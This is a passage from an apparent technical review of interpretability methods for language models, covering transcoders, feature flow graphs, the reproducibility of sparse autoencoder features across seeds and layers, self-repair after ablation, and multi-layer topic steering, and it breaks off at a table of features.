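A diagram is faithful if changing something in the model has the effects the diagram implies. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the model and in its CLT version, then comparing what happened in later layers. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the model better but seemed slightly less faithful. Having more room for shortcuts could explain this, though other causes are possible.

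Per-layer transcoders did about as well as the CLT on cosine similarity. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but it accumulated slightly faster over several layers in the largest ones. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that errors may compound less in the CLT because its paths are shorter. Neither design is clearly more faithful by this test.

A second result looks better for CLTs. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the diagram had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first had on the second's activation. Some of this agreement is guaranteed by the method. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, an intervention is almost bound to confirm a direct arrow, so only the indirect effects through other features really test the diagram.

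Their intervention method also leaves the Copenhagen question open. Adding a CLT feature's decoder vectors at every layer could count its effect twice, because what block 2 writes may partly cause what block 3 writes. To avoid this, they calculate the changed outputs for a range of blocks in advance and hold the blocks at those values. But this also overwrites any effect that one block in the range has on the next, and an amplification chain consists of those effects.

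A more direct test would remove the Copenhagen feature from the output of the first block that writes it, then run the rest of the original model. This would distinguish amplification from cross-layer superposition. The single node only summarises amplification, but it describes cross-layer superposition better than a chain of nodes would.

The per-layer diagram could include steps that the model doesn't take, so it shouldn't be treated as correct in the meantime. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines whether a transcoder responds to small changes in its input the same way the MLP block does. In the late layers of three Gemma 3 models, Google's transcoders matched the block's response less well than a sparse selection of the block's own neurons did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity.

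Comparing outputs doesn't help to choose between the designs either, because two explanations with different internal steps can produce the same classifications. On an image classifier, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders behave very similarly when they replace the MLP blocks. Both work well in the late layers but degrade when they replace every block for every part of the image.

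Bushnaq and colleagues consider neither kind of transcoder faithful enough, so they split the model's weights into components instead of splitting its activations. They train the components so that removing any combination of those a given input doesn't need won't change the output much. On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, this gave a better trade-off between sparsity and prediction loss than both kinds of transcoder under their usual training. The advantage disappeared when all the methods had matching objectives, although the transcoders then overfitted to theirs. The components also failed badly when a long enough search picked the most damaging combination to remove, so they can't serve as the ground truth for transcoders yet.

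### The repetition that remains

Merging features across layers doesn't remove repetition within a layer. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they enlarged either kind of transcoder, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion. A geometric check suggested that the new features were mostly finer divisions of old ones. Their own method used 6,500 to 7,000 components regardless of how many were available.

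Ameisen and colleagues ran into the same problem. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no CLT feature that was active on all of them. They group similar features by hand before they interpret a diagram, so some of the simplicity of the published diagrams comes from this grouping rather than from the CLT.

Redundancy also makes the nodes harder to test one at a time. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that ablating a single CLT feature usually has no effect. On average, only about 185 features per circuit had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. A node can therefore be on a path to the output without the model depending on it.

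Removing groups of features works better. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built CLT diagrams for Gemma 2 2B with two endpoints: the next token, and the score of a linear classifier that reads the residual stream to detect toxic content. Ablating the features found only in the toxicity diagrams lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating those found only in the next-token diagrams changed the token every time but lowered the average score only to 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the features found only in the classifier's diagrams changed the next token in 25% of cases.

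These ablations are good evidence that CLT diagrams can pick out groups of features that matter for a particular result, but they don't test whether the intermediate steps in the diagrams are right. Palit and colleagues also report that diagrams for different prompts and layers share a core of features that enters early and persists through the network. This pattern may reflect the model, but a CLT would tend to produce it anyway, because its early features can write directly to every later block. Repeating the analysis with per-layer transcoders would help show whether the pattern comes from the model or the CLT.

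### What a single node still records

A CLT removes repeated nodes but keeps the feature, and the feature's decoder vectors show how far it reaches. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write all the way to the last, and most fall in between. In the earlier example, the arrow's weight of 1.2 is the sum of contributions of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 from three blocks, and a diagram could print those numbers beside the arrow. A longer decoder vector at a later block would mean that the feature writes more strongly there, and one that points the opposite way would mean that the block helps to erase the feature.

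The decoder vectors can't show why a block wrote what it did. They might show that block 5 strengthened the Copenhagen feature in the stream, but not whether it did so because of that feature, the Denmark feature, or something else in the prompt. The single node is usually enough for a researcher who wants to know which part of the prompt led to the answer. Finding out how the model maintains a feature requires going back to the separate layers and intervening between them.

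## Tracing a feature to its source and removing the source

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues take a feature at the end of a layer and look for a predecessor, an earlier feature that could be its source. They then remove the predecessor and check whether the later feature disappears. Their main experiments use Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs, as in SAE Match.

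### Three places to look

A feature at the end of a layer can come from the previous layer's residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output, and Laptev and colleagues use a separate SAE for each. They trained their own SAEs on the attention output because Gemma Scope's attention SAEs take their input from an earlier point in the attention block. The vector there has 2,048 numbers instead of the residual stream's 2,304, so the directions of those SAEs can't be compared with directions in the stream.

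Let $d$ be the decoder direction of the feature to be traced, and let $d_k^P$ be the decoder directions of the SAE at one of the three places. With all directions scaled to length 1, the similarity score for that place is

$$s_P = \max_k \; d \cdot d_k^P, \qquad P \in \{R, M, A\},$$

where $R$ is the previous residual stream, $M$ the MLP output and $A$ the attention output. The feature with the highest cosine similarity becomes the predecessor at that place. Unlike the permutation in SAE Match, this rule lets several later features share a predecessor. The scores suggest one of four origins:

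| Origin | $s_R$ | $s_M$ and $s_A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over from the previous layer | High | Both low |
| Processed by a block | High | At least one high |
| Newly made by a block | Low | At least one high |
| Unexplained | Low | Both low |

Suppose the old stream contains a component of length 4 for particle physics. The MLP block adds a perpendicular component of length 3 for measurement, and attention adds nothing relevant, so the sum has length 5. If the next SAE learns this sum as one feature, and the earlier SAEs each have a feature for their own component, then $s_R = 4/5 = 0.8$ and $s_M = 3/5 = 0.6$. The best attention match might score 0.08, about what the best of 16,000 random directions would reach in 2,304 dimensions. A feature with these scores is classified as processed.

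If the MLP block had added a component of length 1 instead, the scores would be $s_R = 0.97$ and $s_M = 0.24$, and the feature would probably count as carried over. No natural boundary separates the two cases. Laptev and colleagues set the thresholds for "high" and "low" separately for each layer, so the number of features of each type depends partly on those choices.

A block can also have a high score without changing what a feature means. If an MLP block strengthens a particle-physics component along its existing direction, both $s_R$ and $s_M$ are high and the feature counts as processed. This would happen at every step of an amplification chain like the one for Copenhagen.

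### Chaining matches into a flow graph

Laptev and colleagues follow a feature over many layers by repeating the match. They find the feature's predecessor in the previous residual stream, then that feature's predecessor, and so on back to layer 0. At each layer they also record MLP and attention features with high enough scores, and they call the result a flow graph. They match backwards because forward matching shows where a feature goes but is less useful for finding new or transformed features.

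Their main example starts from feature 14548 at layer 24, which has a Neuronpedia description about particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model. These are some of its predecessors in the residual stream, with shortened descriptions:

| Layer | Description of the matched feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | Neglect or care in family relationships |
| 3 | Study results and causes |
| 4 | Particle physics and interactions |
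| 5 | Mathematical notation or scientific data |
| 6 | Dark matter detection and experiments |
| 7 | Particle physics measurements |
| 11 | Particle physics, especially W and Z bosons |
| 17 | Gauge bosons and their interactions |
| 23 | Particle physics and interactions |

From layer 7 on, the descriptions stay on particle physics and move gradually from measurement towards theory. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the graph was about science and experiment in general until layer 7, where an MLP feature for datasets and classification added something new. An MLP feature for gauge theories seems to have a similar role at layer 17. They call the residual features at these two layers "processed".

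The scores at layer 7 don't clearly support that label. The residual predecessor scores only 0.30, compared with 0.82 for the MLP feature. If the two predecessors' directions are perpendicular, the residual predecessor accounts for 9% of the squared length of the new direction and the MLP feature for 67%. By the table of origins, this looks more like a newly made feature. When Laptev and colleagues build graphs to promote a topic by steering, they cut the graph where the residual score $s_R$ falls below 0.5. That rule would cut this graph at layer 7, and also at layer 17, where the residual score is 0.48 and the MLP score is 0.79.

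The part of the graph before layer 7 is therefore weak evidence about the feature's history. Some direction in the previous layer is always the most similar, so a backward trace reaches layer 0 even if the feature first appeared much later. The layer 0 match, a feature for family relationships, is probably an example of this.

A long enough chain of strong matches can also end at an unrelated feature. Layers 24 and 7 are 17 steps apart. If every step had a cosine similarity of 0.9 and each change of direction were perpendicular to all the earlier directions, the similarity between the first and last features would be $0.9^{17}$, or about 0.17. The two features might still be active on the same text, since a feature's direction can drift without changing its activity, but the cosines alone can't establish this.

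Another flow graph shows how hard it can be to tell inheritance from a wrong match. It starts from a layer 12 feature for mentions of London, but many of the earlier features are about fashion. Laptev and colleagues conclude that the London feature retains the meaning of its predecessors. They cite an earlier experiment by Chalnev and colleagues, in which strong steering with the London feature produced text about fashion and exhibitions. This result independently supports the match to some extent, although text about London could plausibly mention fashion shows anyway.

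### Checking that predecessors are active

A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that two features are ever active together. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched features of a good SAE and a deliberately degraded one to the same 22 target features. Across both SAEs, a match's cosine similarity correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of how specifically ablating the SAE feature affected the target. But one match in the degraded SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.92 even though the SAE feature was never active for its target. Two matches in the good SAE had similarities above 0.9999 and failed in the same way.

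Laptev and colleagues checked for this on general web text, short children's stories, mathematical text and Python code. They took 250 samples from each dataset and five random tokens from each sample, for 5,000 tokens in all. For every active residual-stream feature at every layer, they recorded which of its three predecessors were also active. They labelled a feature "From RES" if only the residual predecessor was active and "From MLP" if only the MLP predecessor was. They used seven such labels, one for each combination of active predecessors, and labelled features with no active predecessor "From nowhere".

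These groups are based on activity, while the four origins in the earlier table are based on similarity scores, but the two should agree if cosine matching works. On the plots for layers 8 and 18, features from the MLP group tend to have a high $s_M$ and a low $s_R$. This is meaningful evidence because only about 100 of 16,000 features are active on a token, so a randomly chosen predecessor would be active less than 1% of the time.

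The statistical tests add less. Laptev and colleagues compared the scores of every pair of groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another, and calculated the share of comparisons with a p-value below 0.001. They expected two groups to differ in a score mainly when the corresponding predecessor was active in only one of them. The "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT" groups differed in $s_A$ in every comparison, but they also differed in $s_R$ in 67% of comparisons and in $s_M$ in 72%, even though the residual and MLP predecessors had the same status in both groups. In a large sample, even a slight difference can produce a p-value this low.

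A feature's group also depends on the token. Of the features that were in "From RES" on at least one token, 72% were in "From nowhere" on another. For "From MLP", the figure was 82%. The similarity scores are computed from fixed weights, so they give a feature the same origin in all contexts, even though its active predecessors vary between them. Laptev and colleagues acknowledge that one would need to estimate the most probable groups for each feature.

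### How the groups change with depth

"From nowhere" was the largest group overall. The shares of "From nowhere" and "From RES" varied a lot in layers 0 to 5, and the proportions were then fairly stable up to layer 15. The share of "From RES" rose from layer 16 onwards, while "From MLP" rose briefly around layer 18 and then declined. Laptev and colleagues conclude that later layers may form fewer new features and mostly pass on existing ones.

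The rise in carried-over features agrees with SAE Match, which also found better matches in the later layers of the same model, though both methods compare decoder directions and use Gemma Scope SAEs. It seems to conflict with Balcells and colleagues' finding that turnover in GPT-2 small was highest in the later layers. However, the models differ, and the criterion here is much looser. A predecessor only has to be active on the same token, whereas Balcells and colleagues required a very high correlation over many tokens. A general feature followed by a more specialised one would often meet the first criterion but not the second.

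The size of each group also depends on the quality of the SAEs. Few features in Gemma had an active attention predecessor, but attention groups were much more common in Llama-3.1-8B, where the SAEs were ready-made ones from the Llama Scope collection. Laptev and colleagues suspect that they didn't train their own attention SAEs for Gemma well enough, and they expect the Llama results to show more accurately where features come from. If so, some of the Gemma features labelled "From nowhere" may have come from attention. The general trend with depth was similar in Llama, where "From RES" also rose in the later layers.

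Other features may have no active predecessor because the match is wrong or because several features produced them together, as in the combinations that Droste and colleagues found.

### Removing the predecessor

For the causal test, Laptev and colleagues used 35 web texts, five random tokens from each, and layers 6, 12 and 18. They sampled up to 25 active features for each token and layer, which gave 13,106 features in total. For each feature with an active predecessor, they removed the predecessor on that token only. If $h$ is the vector at the predecessor's location, $a$ its activation and $d_p$ its decoder direction, the intervention is

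$$h \leftarrow h + (r-1)\,a\,d_p.$$

Setting $r = 0$ is ordinary ablation, and $r = 1$ changes nothing. They then recalculated the target feature at the end of the layer and used two measures. The success rate is the share of features with an active predecessor that became inactive. The activation change is

$$1 - \frac{z_{\mathrm{new}}}{z_{\mathrm{old}}},$$

where $z$ is the target's activation. It is 1 if the target disappears and 0 if nothing happens.

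The experiment compared four ways of choosing what to remove: the most similar feature, one chosen at random from the five most similar, all five, and the partner from SAE Match's permutation. Success rates ranged from 30% to 70%, depending on the method and on which predecessors were removed. The random choice did much worse than the most similar feature, even though it was also among the five closest candidates and would sometimes have been the same feature. This is good evidence that the ranking by cosine similarity carries causal information.

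For MLP and attention predecessors, removing all five worked about as well as removing only the most similar. The two methods differed mainly when a residual predecessor was active together with one from a block, and Laptev and colleagues suggest that the single match misses some causes in those cases. They plot the permutation match but base their conclusions on the other three methods. On layers 14 and 15, the cosine match explained slightly more of the variance than the best permutation did (79.1% compared with 78.6%).

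The success rates of the four methods aren't strictly comparable, because each has a different denominator. The top-five rate includes a feature if any of its five candidate predecessors is active, and many more features had both a residual and an MLP predecessor under this method than under the others. The rates also leave out features with no active predecessor. If 40% of active features had none, and removal succeeded for 60% of the rest, the method would have identified a sufficient cause for only 36% of active features.

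### How much of the effect is arithmetic

Part of the effect of removing a predecessor follows directly from its similarity to the target. Suppose the predecessor has an activation of 10 and its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the target's. If the target's encoder vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as its decoder vector, removing the predecessor lowers the target's pre-activation by 9, for example from 12 to 3. With a JumpReLU threshold of 4, the target becomes inactive and the removal counts as a success. With a threshold of 2, the target stays active at 3 and the removal counts as a failure, even though the activation change is 0.75.

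For an MLP predecessor, the experiment consists only of this calculation, because the model adds the MLP output to the stream at the end of the layer and no other block runs before the target SAE encodes the result. The experiment can show whether the predecessor contributes enough to keep the target active, but not how the model responds to the removal. After removing an MLP predecessor, Laptev and colleagues sometimes found a newly active predecessor in the attention output of the same layer. This is puzzling because the model had already computed that output before the MLP block ran. They attribute it to sporadic behaviour in the model's computations, but a measurement error seems at least as likely.

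Removing a residual predecessor is more informative, because the attention and MLP blocks then run on the changed residual stream. They can restore the missing component, leave it out or stop writing their own contribution. When a feature had both a residual predecessor and one in a block, removing the residual one often deactivated the other too. This fits amplification better than cross-layer superposition, in which the block's contribution would have remained.

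Laptev and colleagues usually had to remove all of a target feature's active predecessors to make the target disappear. Even then, the target often stayed active, in many cases about as often as it disappeared. They take this to mean that their method misses some of the causes. The remaining activation could come from a feature with a different direction, from another token through attention, or from the part of the vector that the SAE didn't reconstruct. One of the blocks might also have compensated for the removal.

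Laptev and colleagues also varied $r$ from −2 to 3. Below 1, the activation change grew nonlinearly, which they interpret as a sign that other causal paths still carried information. The thresholds could also produce this pattern. As $r$ falls, a target's activation may decline steadily until it reaches the threshold and then drop to zero. Averaging over many features with different thresholds would turn these drops into a smooth curve.

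### From the later feature to the output

The ablation results show that removing the matched predecessor often weakens the later feature, and that removing the closest match usually works better than removing another nearby direction. They don't show that the later feature affects what the model writes. Ablation would have the same effect on a component that the residual stream carries forward but no later block reads, because removing it from one layer also removes it from the next.

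Laptev and colleagues measured the change in prediction loss when they rescaled predecessors. The changes were small, on a scale that ends at 0.1% of the original loss, but they removed only a few features on a single token. Reducing a residual and an MLP predecessor together raised the loss more than reducing a residual predecessor alone. But a predecessor can affect the output by many routes besides the matched feature, so measuring the later feature's own effect would require ablating that feature.

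Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows why this distinction matters. When a model answers a question about the colour of grass, two middle-layer features for "green" are active on the same token. They activate on similar text and promote similar output tokens. Inhibiting the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second leaves it unchanged. The second feature connects mainly to later features for numerical colour codes. When the prompt asks for the hex value of green, inhibiting this feature changes the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

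These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, and the experiment doesn't compare matched copies in adjacent layers. But it shows that an active feature with the right meaning may not affect a given answer. Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.7 rank groups of three to five similar features, to test whether it could identify the one in each group that would change an answer. The score was the correct feature's average position in the ranking, where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most strongly, and 0.381 when it also saw the later features that each candidate connects to. This suggests that a feature's later connections provide information about its effects that its activating texts don't, though there were only ten groups and the better ranking was still far from reliable. A flow graph traced backwards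 from a feature doesn't include those later connections.

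## Persistence as evidence that a feature is robust

A feature that turns up in layer after layer seems more trustworthy than one that turns up once, and it is tempting to call it robust. That word can stand for three different claims:

- **Not an artefact:** the feature reflects something the model has learned, and isn't a quirk of one dictionary.
- **Reproducible:** a new dictionary trained on the same layer would contain it again.
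- **Damage-tolerant:** the feature still has its effect on the output when one layer fails to carry it.

Finding a match for a feature in the next layer is some evidence that the feature is reproducible, weaker evidence that it is not an artefact, and almost no evidence that it tolerates damage.

### Would an untrained model show matches too?

Two separately trained SAEs are unlikely to learn matching directions by chance, so a feature that appears in both is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14, while researchers usually require at least 0.7 for a match.

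A feature's persistence across adjacent layers doesn't rule out an artefact shared by both SAEs. The two SAEs are usually trained with the same objective and on the same text. Much of their input is also the same, because the later residual stream contains the earlier one. Lawson and colleagues found that adjacent layers are more alike in larger models, so those models may show more matches without having learned anything more.

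An untrained transformer would be a good control because it has residual connections and processes real text but has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another they used Pythia's weights from before training. A language model then wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text activate the feature.

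In many settings, descriptions of features from randomised models scored about as well as those from trained models. The gap was wider in the smallest model than in larger ones. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that replaced a token's usual starting vector with fresh random noise each time the token occurred. So a persistent feature with a clear label might still reflect only patterns in the text, rather than anything the model learned.

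Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers. In randomised models, most features at every depth were active on only one token or a few. A persistent feature for a single word is therefore harder to tell from an artefact than one for an abstract topic, because an untrained model would be unlikely to produce the latter.

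These experiments score each layer separately. A literature search found no measurement of how many features match between adjacent layers of an untrained transformer, and the indirect evidence is mixed. An untrained model's residual stream carries vectors forward from layer to layer, as a trained model's does, which should produce matches. But *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds on one layer of an untrained GPT-2 found mostly different features, so SAEs trained on two adjacent layers would probably find different features too.

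One possible reason for the disagreement is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and these dictionaries have only 16,384 features, so an SAE can't give every token its own feature. In an untrained model, one grouping of tokens may be about as good as another. SAEs at adjacent layers might still learn the same arbitrary grouping if they started from the same random weights. The missing control should therefore use a different seed for each layer's SAE.

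If untrained models had as many matches as trained ones, a match alone would be almost no evidence that the model had learned anything. The results across seeds make that outcome less likely, but they don't replace counting the matches in untrained models.

### Finding the feature again with a new seed

Even in trained models, SAEs often fail to reproduce each other's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder weights. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

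*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures how often each feature of one SAE reappears in others. Its main experiment trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared the features of one with those of the other 95. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and just under a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test doesn't compare encoders, though the models and SAEs also differ.

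The average match rate between seeds gives a baseline for persistence. If layer 8's output were identical to layer 7's, an SAE trained on layer 8 would be equivalent to another SAE trained on layer 7 with a different seed, and about a quarter of layer 7's features would still have no match in it. Any count of features that "disappear" between layers therefore includes some that are still present but that the second SAE didn't learn.

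Separate training could therefore explain part of the turnover that Balcells and colleagues found in GPT-2, but it probably doesn't explain why turnover rises in the later layers, because SAE features in GPT-2 become more reproducible with depth. At layer 4, 34% of features were stable and 22% were unstable, while at layer 10, 48% were stable and 3% were unstable. The comparison with Balcells and colleagues' results is loose because they used other SAEs and matched features by activity.

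The paper also directly tests whether persistent features are more reproducible. With 21 SAEs per layer of GPT-2, stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer at a cosine similarity of 0.7. A next-layer match is therefore evidence that a new training run would find the feature again.

Part of this result follows from how the two groups were defined, though. If adjacent layers were identical, stable features would match the next layer's SAE at least 95% of the time and unstable ones at most 5%. The more similar two layers are, the more the layer test just repeats the seed test. Frequency may also contribute. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so an SAE at either layer is trained on more examples of the stable ones.

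How much a next-layer match raises the probability that a feature is stable depends on the layer. Suppose that 80% of stable features and 20% of unstable ones have a match. Excluding features that fall between these two groups, 61% of features at layer 4 are stable, and 86% of those with a match would be. At layer 10, the share would rise only from 94% to 98%. Under these assumptions, persistence would be most informative in the early layers, where SAEs are least reliable.

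Reproducibility also depends on how the SAE is trained. The SAEs above are TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active per token. In SAEs that instead penalise the total size of the activations, only 0.3% of features were unstable at a similar sparsity, but these SAEs explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%). A low reappearance rate can therefore be due to the training method as much as to the feature itself.

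### Stable information, unstable features

A feature that doesn't reappear may still describe something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the unstable features of one SAE lay mostly in the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space as those of another. The SAEs seemed to divide the same region in different ways.

This can happen when features lie in a plane. Suppose one SAE covers the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another uses the three directions halfway between them. Every feature's best match then has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature counts as shared, although both SAEs describe the same plane. The paper reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features they found in the plane reappeared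 only about 25% of the time.

The same thing could happen between layers. If layer 7's SAE uses the first three directions and layer 8's uses the other three, a matching method will count three features as lost and three as new, even though the model only carried the plane forward. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that the underlying information is fragile.

Groups of features can be similar even across separately trained models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) paired features by how well their activations correlate, then compared the two sets of paired directions with a measure that ignores rotation. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the similarity was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Typically only about 20% of the pairs were kept for the comparison, so the result supports a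 shared core of features but doesn't show that the full dictionaries match.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, removing stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This suggests that important features are generally reproducible, but Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite for the most important ones. They ranked features by how much the prediction loss rose when they set each feature to zero. In five of ten models, including GPT-2, only 5 to 11% of the 50 highest-ranked features reappeared with another seed, compared with 47 to 63% of the whole dictionary.

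They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values that early MLP blocks write into a few dimensions. In the middle layers, these values put 70 to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE could represent that direction with one feature, but it often uses several partly aligned features whose other components cancel, and each seed produces a different set. These features make up only about 1% of the dictionary, which explains why random samples of stable and unstable features can give the opposite result.

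Early blocks write a direction that still dominates the residual stream in the middle layers, so the direction persists in the model. Yet the features that represent it are among the least reproducible in the dictionary, and there is no reason to expect the SAEs of adjacent layers to agree on them either. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of the top 50 features that reappeared to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. In the two Gemma 2 models, where the direction is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top features reappeared without any correction.

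### Same direction, different effect

Reappearing with the same direction is a fairly weak kind of reproducibility, because someone who plans to edit a model also needs to know whether the new feature would have the same effect as the original. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch.

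The experiment trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings and sampled 128 features from each SAE. It matched every sampled feature one-to-one with a feature of each of the other four SAEs by decoder direction, which gives 2,560 pairs per setting. It then ablated the two features of a pair separately. If $\delta$ is the change that the first ablation causes in the model's final output and $\delta'$ the change that the second causes, the output error is

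$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A second ablation that had exactly the same effect at half the size would just pass.

| Setting | Active features per patch | Pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
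| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 76 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

A match counts as strong if the cosine similarity is above 0.7 for both the decoder directions and the encoder directions. No weaker match passed in these settings, so similar directions seem to be necessary, but they are not sufficient, since between 11% and 41% of strong matches failed. The passes are unlikely to be due to chance, because no pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when the matches were shuffled.

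Most of the failures have a simple explanation. Before any later layer runs, one can compare what the two features add to the vectors at the edited layer. With decoder directions of length 1, the relative squared difference is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is that of the two features' activations across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. Take two features of equal size with $c = 0.95$. If $\rho$ is also 0.95, the difference is about 0.20, within the limit. If $\rho$ is 0.90, it is 0.29. Two features can point almost the same way and still fail because they are active on somewhat different patches.

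This comparison at the edited layer wrongly predicted the outcome of the full test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Direction did not always predict effect here, mainly because it does not reflect how active a feature is. Two nearly identical contributions rarely had different effects in later layers, although one such pair kept failing on new images.

The pass rates may not hold for language models. These SAEs were trained on 4,000 images, and the one with the lowest rate had 552 features active per patch, far more than the SAEs in most language-model studies. The shortcut also doesn't work for features matched between layers, because the same vector can have different effects at different layers.

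### When later layers compensate

Reproducibility concerns the dictionary, so it doesn't show that the model tolerates damage. Every newly trained SAE could find a feature whose effect would disappear if a single layer failed.

Models can tolerate some damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in a language model as it recalled facts, and found that another attention layer often compensated. They also found late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the leading answer. These blocks might lower it less when an ablation has already weakened the answer, which would restore part of the lost score. This self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups.

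Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models when they removed individual attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was partial, the amount of the effect that returned varied widely between prompts, and on some prompts the model overcorrected. Some of the repair came from normalisation and did not require backup components. For example, suppose a head writes a vector of length 3 and the rest of the stream is a perpendicular vector of length 4, so their sum has length 5. Removing the head's vector leaves a length of 4, so normalisation makes what remains 5/4 times as large as it was before the removal. If the rest contributed 2 to the answer's score, it now contributes 2.5.

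How a feature comes to be present in several layers determines whether the copies protect against damage. If the residual stream only carries forward what layer 10 wrote, removing the feature at layer 12 also removes it from every later layer, so the extra copies give the later blocks no added protection.

Copies do help if several layers write the feature from separate sources, or if a later layer writes more when the feature is missing. Suppose layer 10 contributes 1.0 to the score of the answer "Paris". Layer 14 normally contributes another 0.2, but contributes 0.8 if layer 10's part is absent. The possible ablations give:

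| Removed | Remaining score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | – |
| Layer 10's contribution | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Layer 14's contribution | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 | 1.2 |

The first ablation makes layer 10 look much less important than it is, because the layer supplied 1.0 and removing it caused a drop of only 0.4. The two separate drops add up to 0.6, half the drop from removing both contributions together. A researcher who tested one layer at a time could conclude that the feature hardly matters, even though the model depends on it and has a backup.

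Two changes to the experiment can expose this. One is to remove the feature from every layer that writes it and compare the resulting drop with the sum of the drops from removing it at each layer separately. The other is to hold layer 14 at its usual output while removing layer 10's contribution, which gives the full drop of 1.0. Laptev and colleagues also found that a feature often stayed active until they had removed all its active predecessors.

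Ablation can also overstate a feature's importance. According to Delisle and Tan, features that jointly represent the dominant direction have other components that cancel. If two of them contribute $v + u$ and $v - u$, their sum is $2v$. Removing the first leaves $v - u$, which has a $-u$ component that the sum lacked. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100% of the average increase in loss from removing the whole feature. Most of the damage came from the broken cancellation, so a large ablation effect doesn't show that the model was using the feature.

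The functional coherence of a crosscoder feature also doesn't show whether persistence makes it tolerant of damage, because that test removes a layer only from the crosscoder's input and leaves the model intact. A direct test would take persistent and short-lived features with similar direct effects on the output, remove each from one layer, and measure how much of its effect the later layers restore. If persistence makes a feature tolerant of damage, the later layers should restore more of the effect for persistent features.

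## Steering a topic through several layers at once

If later layers can restore a feature removed from one layer, removing it from several should work better. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev and colleagues tried this on whole topics. They started with a few features for a topic and found more using flow graphs, which link each feature to those in other layers with the most similar decoder directions. They then weakened or strengthened these features while Gemma 2 2B generated text.

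### Suppressing a topic

The topic they tried to suppress was "Scientific concepts and entities", which includes black holes and quantum mechanics. Laptev and colleagues chose ten residual-stream features by their Neuronpedia descriptions:

| Layer | Feature | Description (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9811 | Gravity and its influences |
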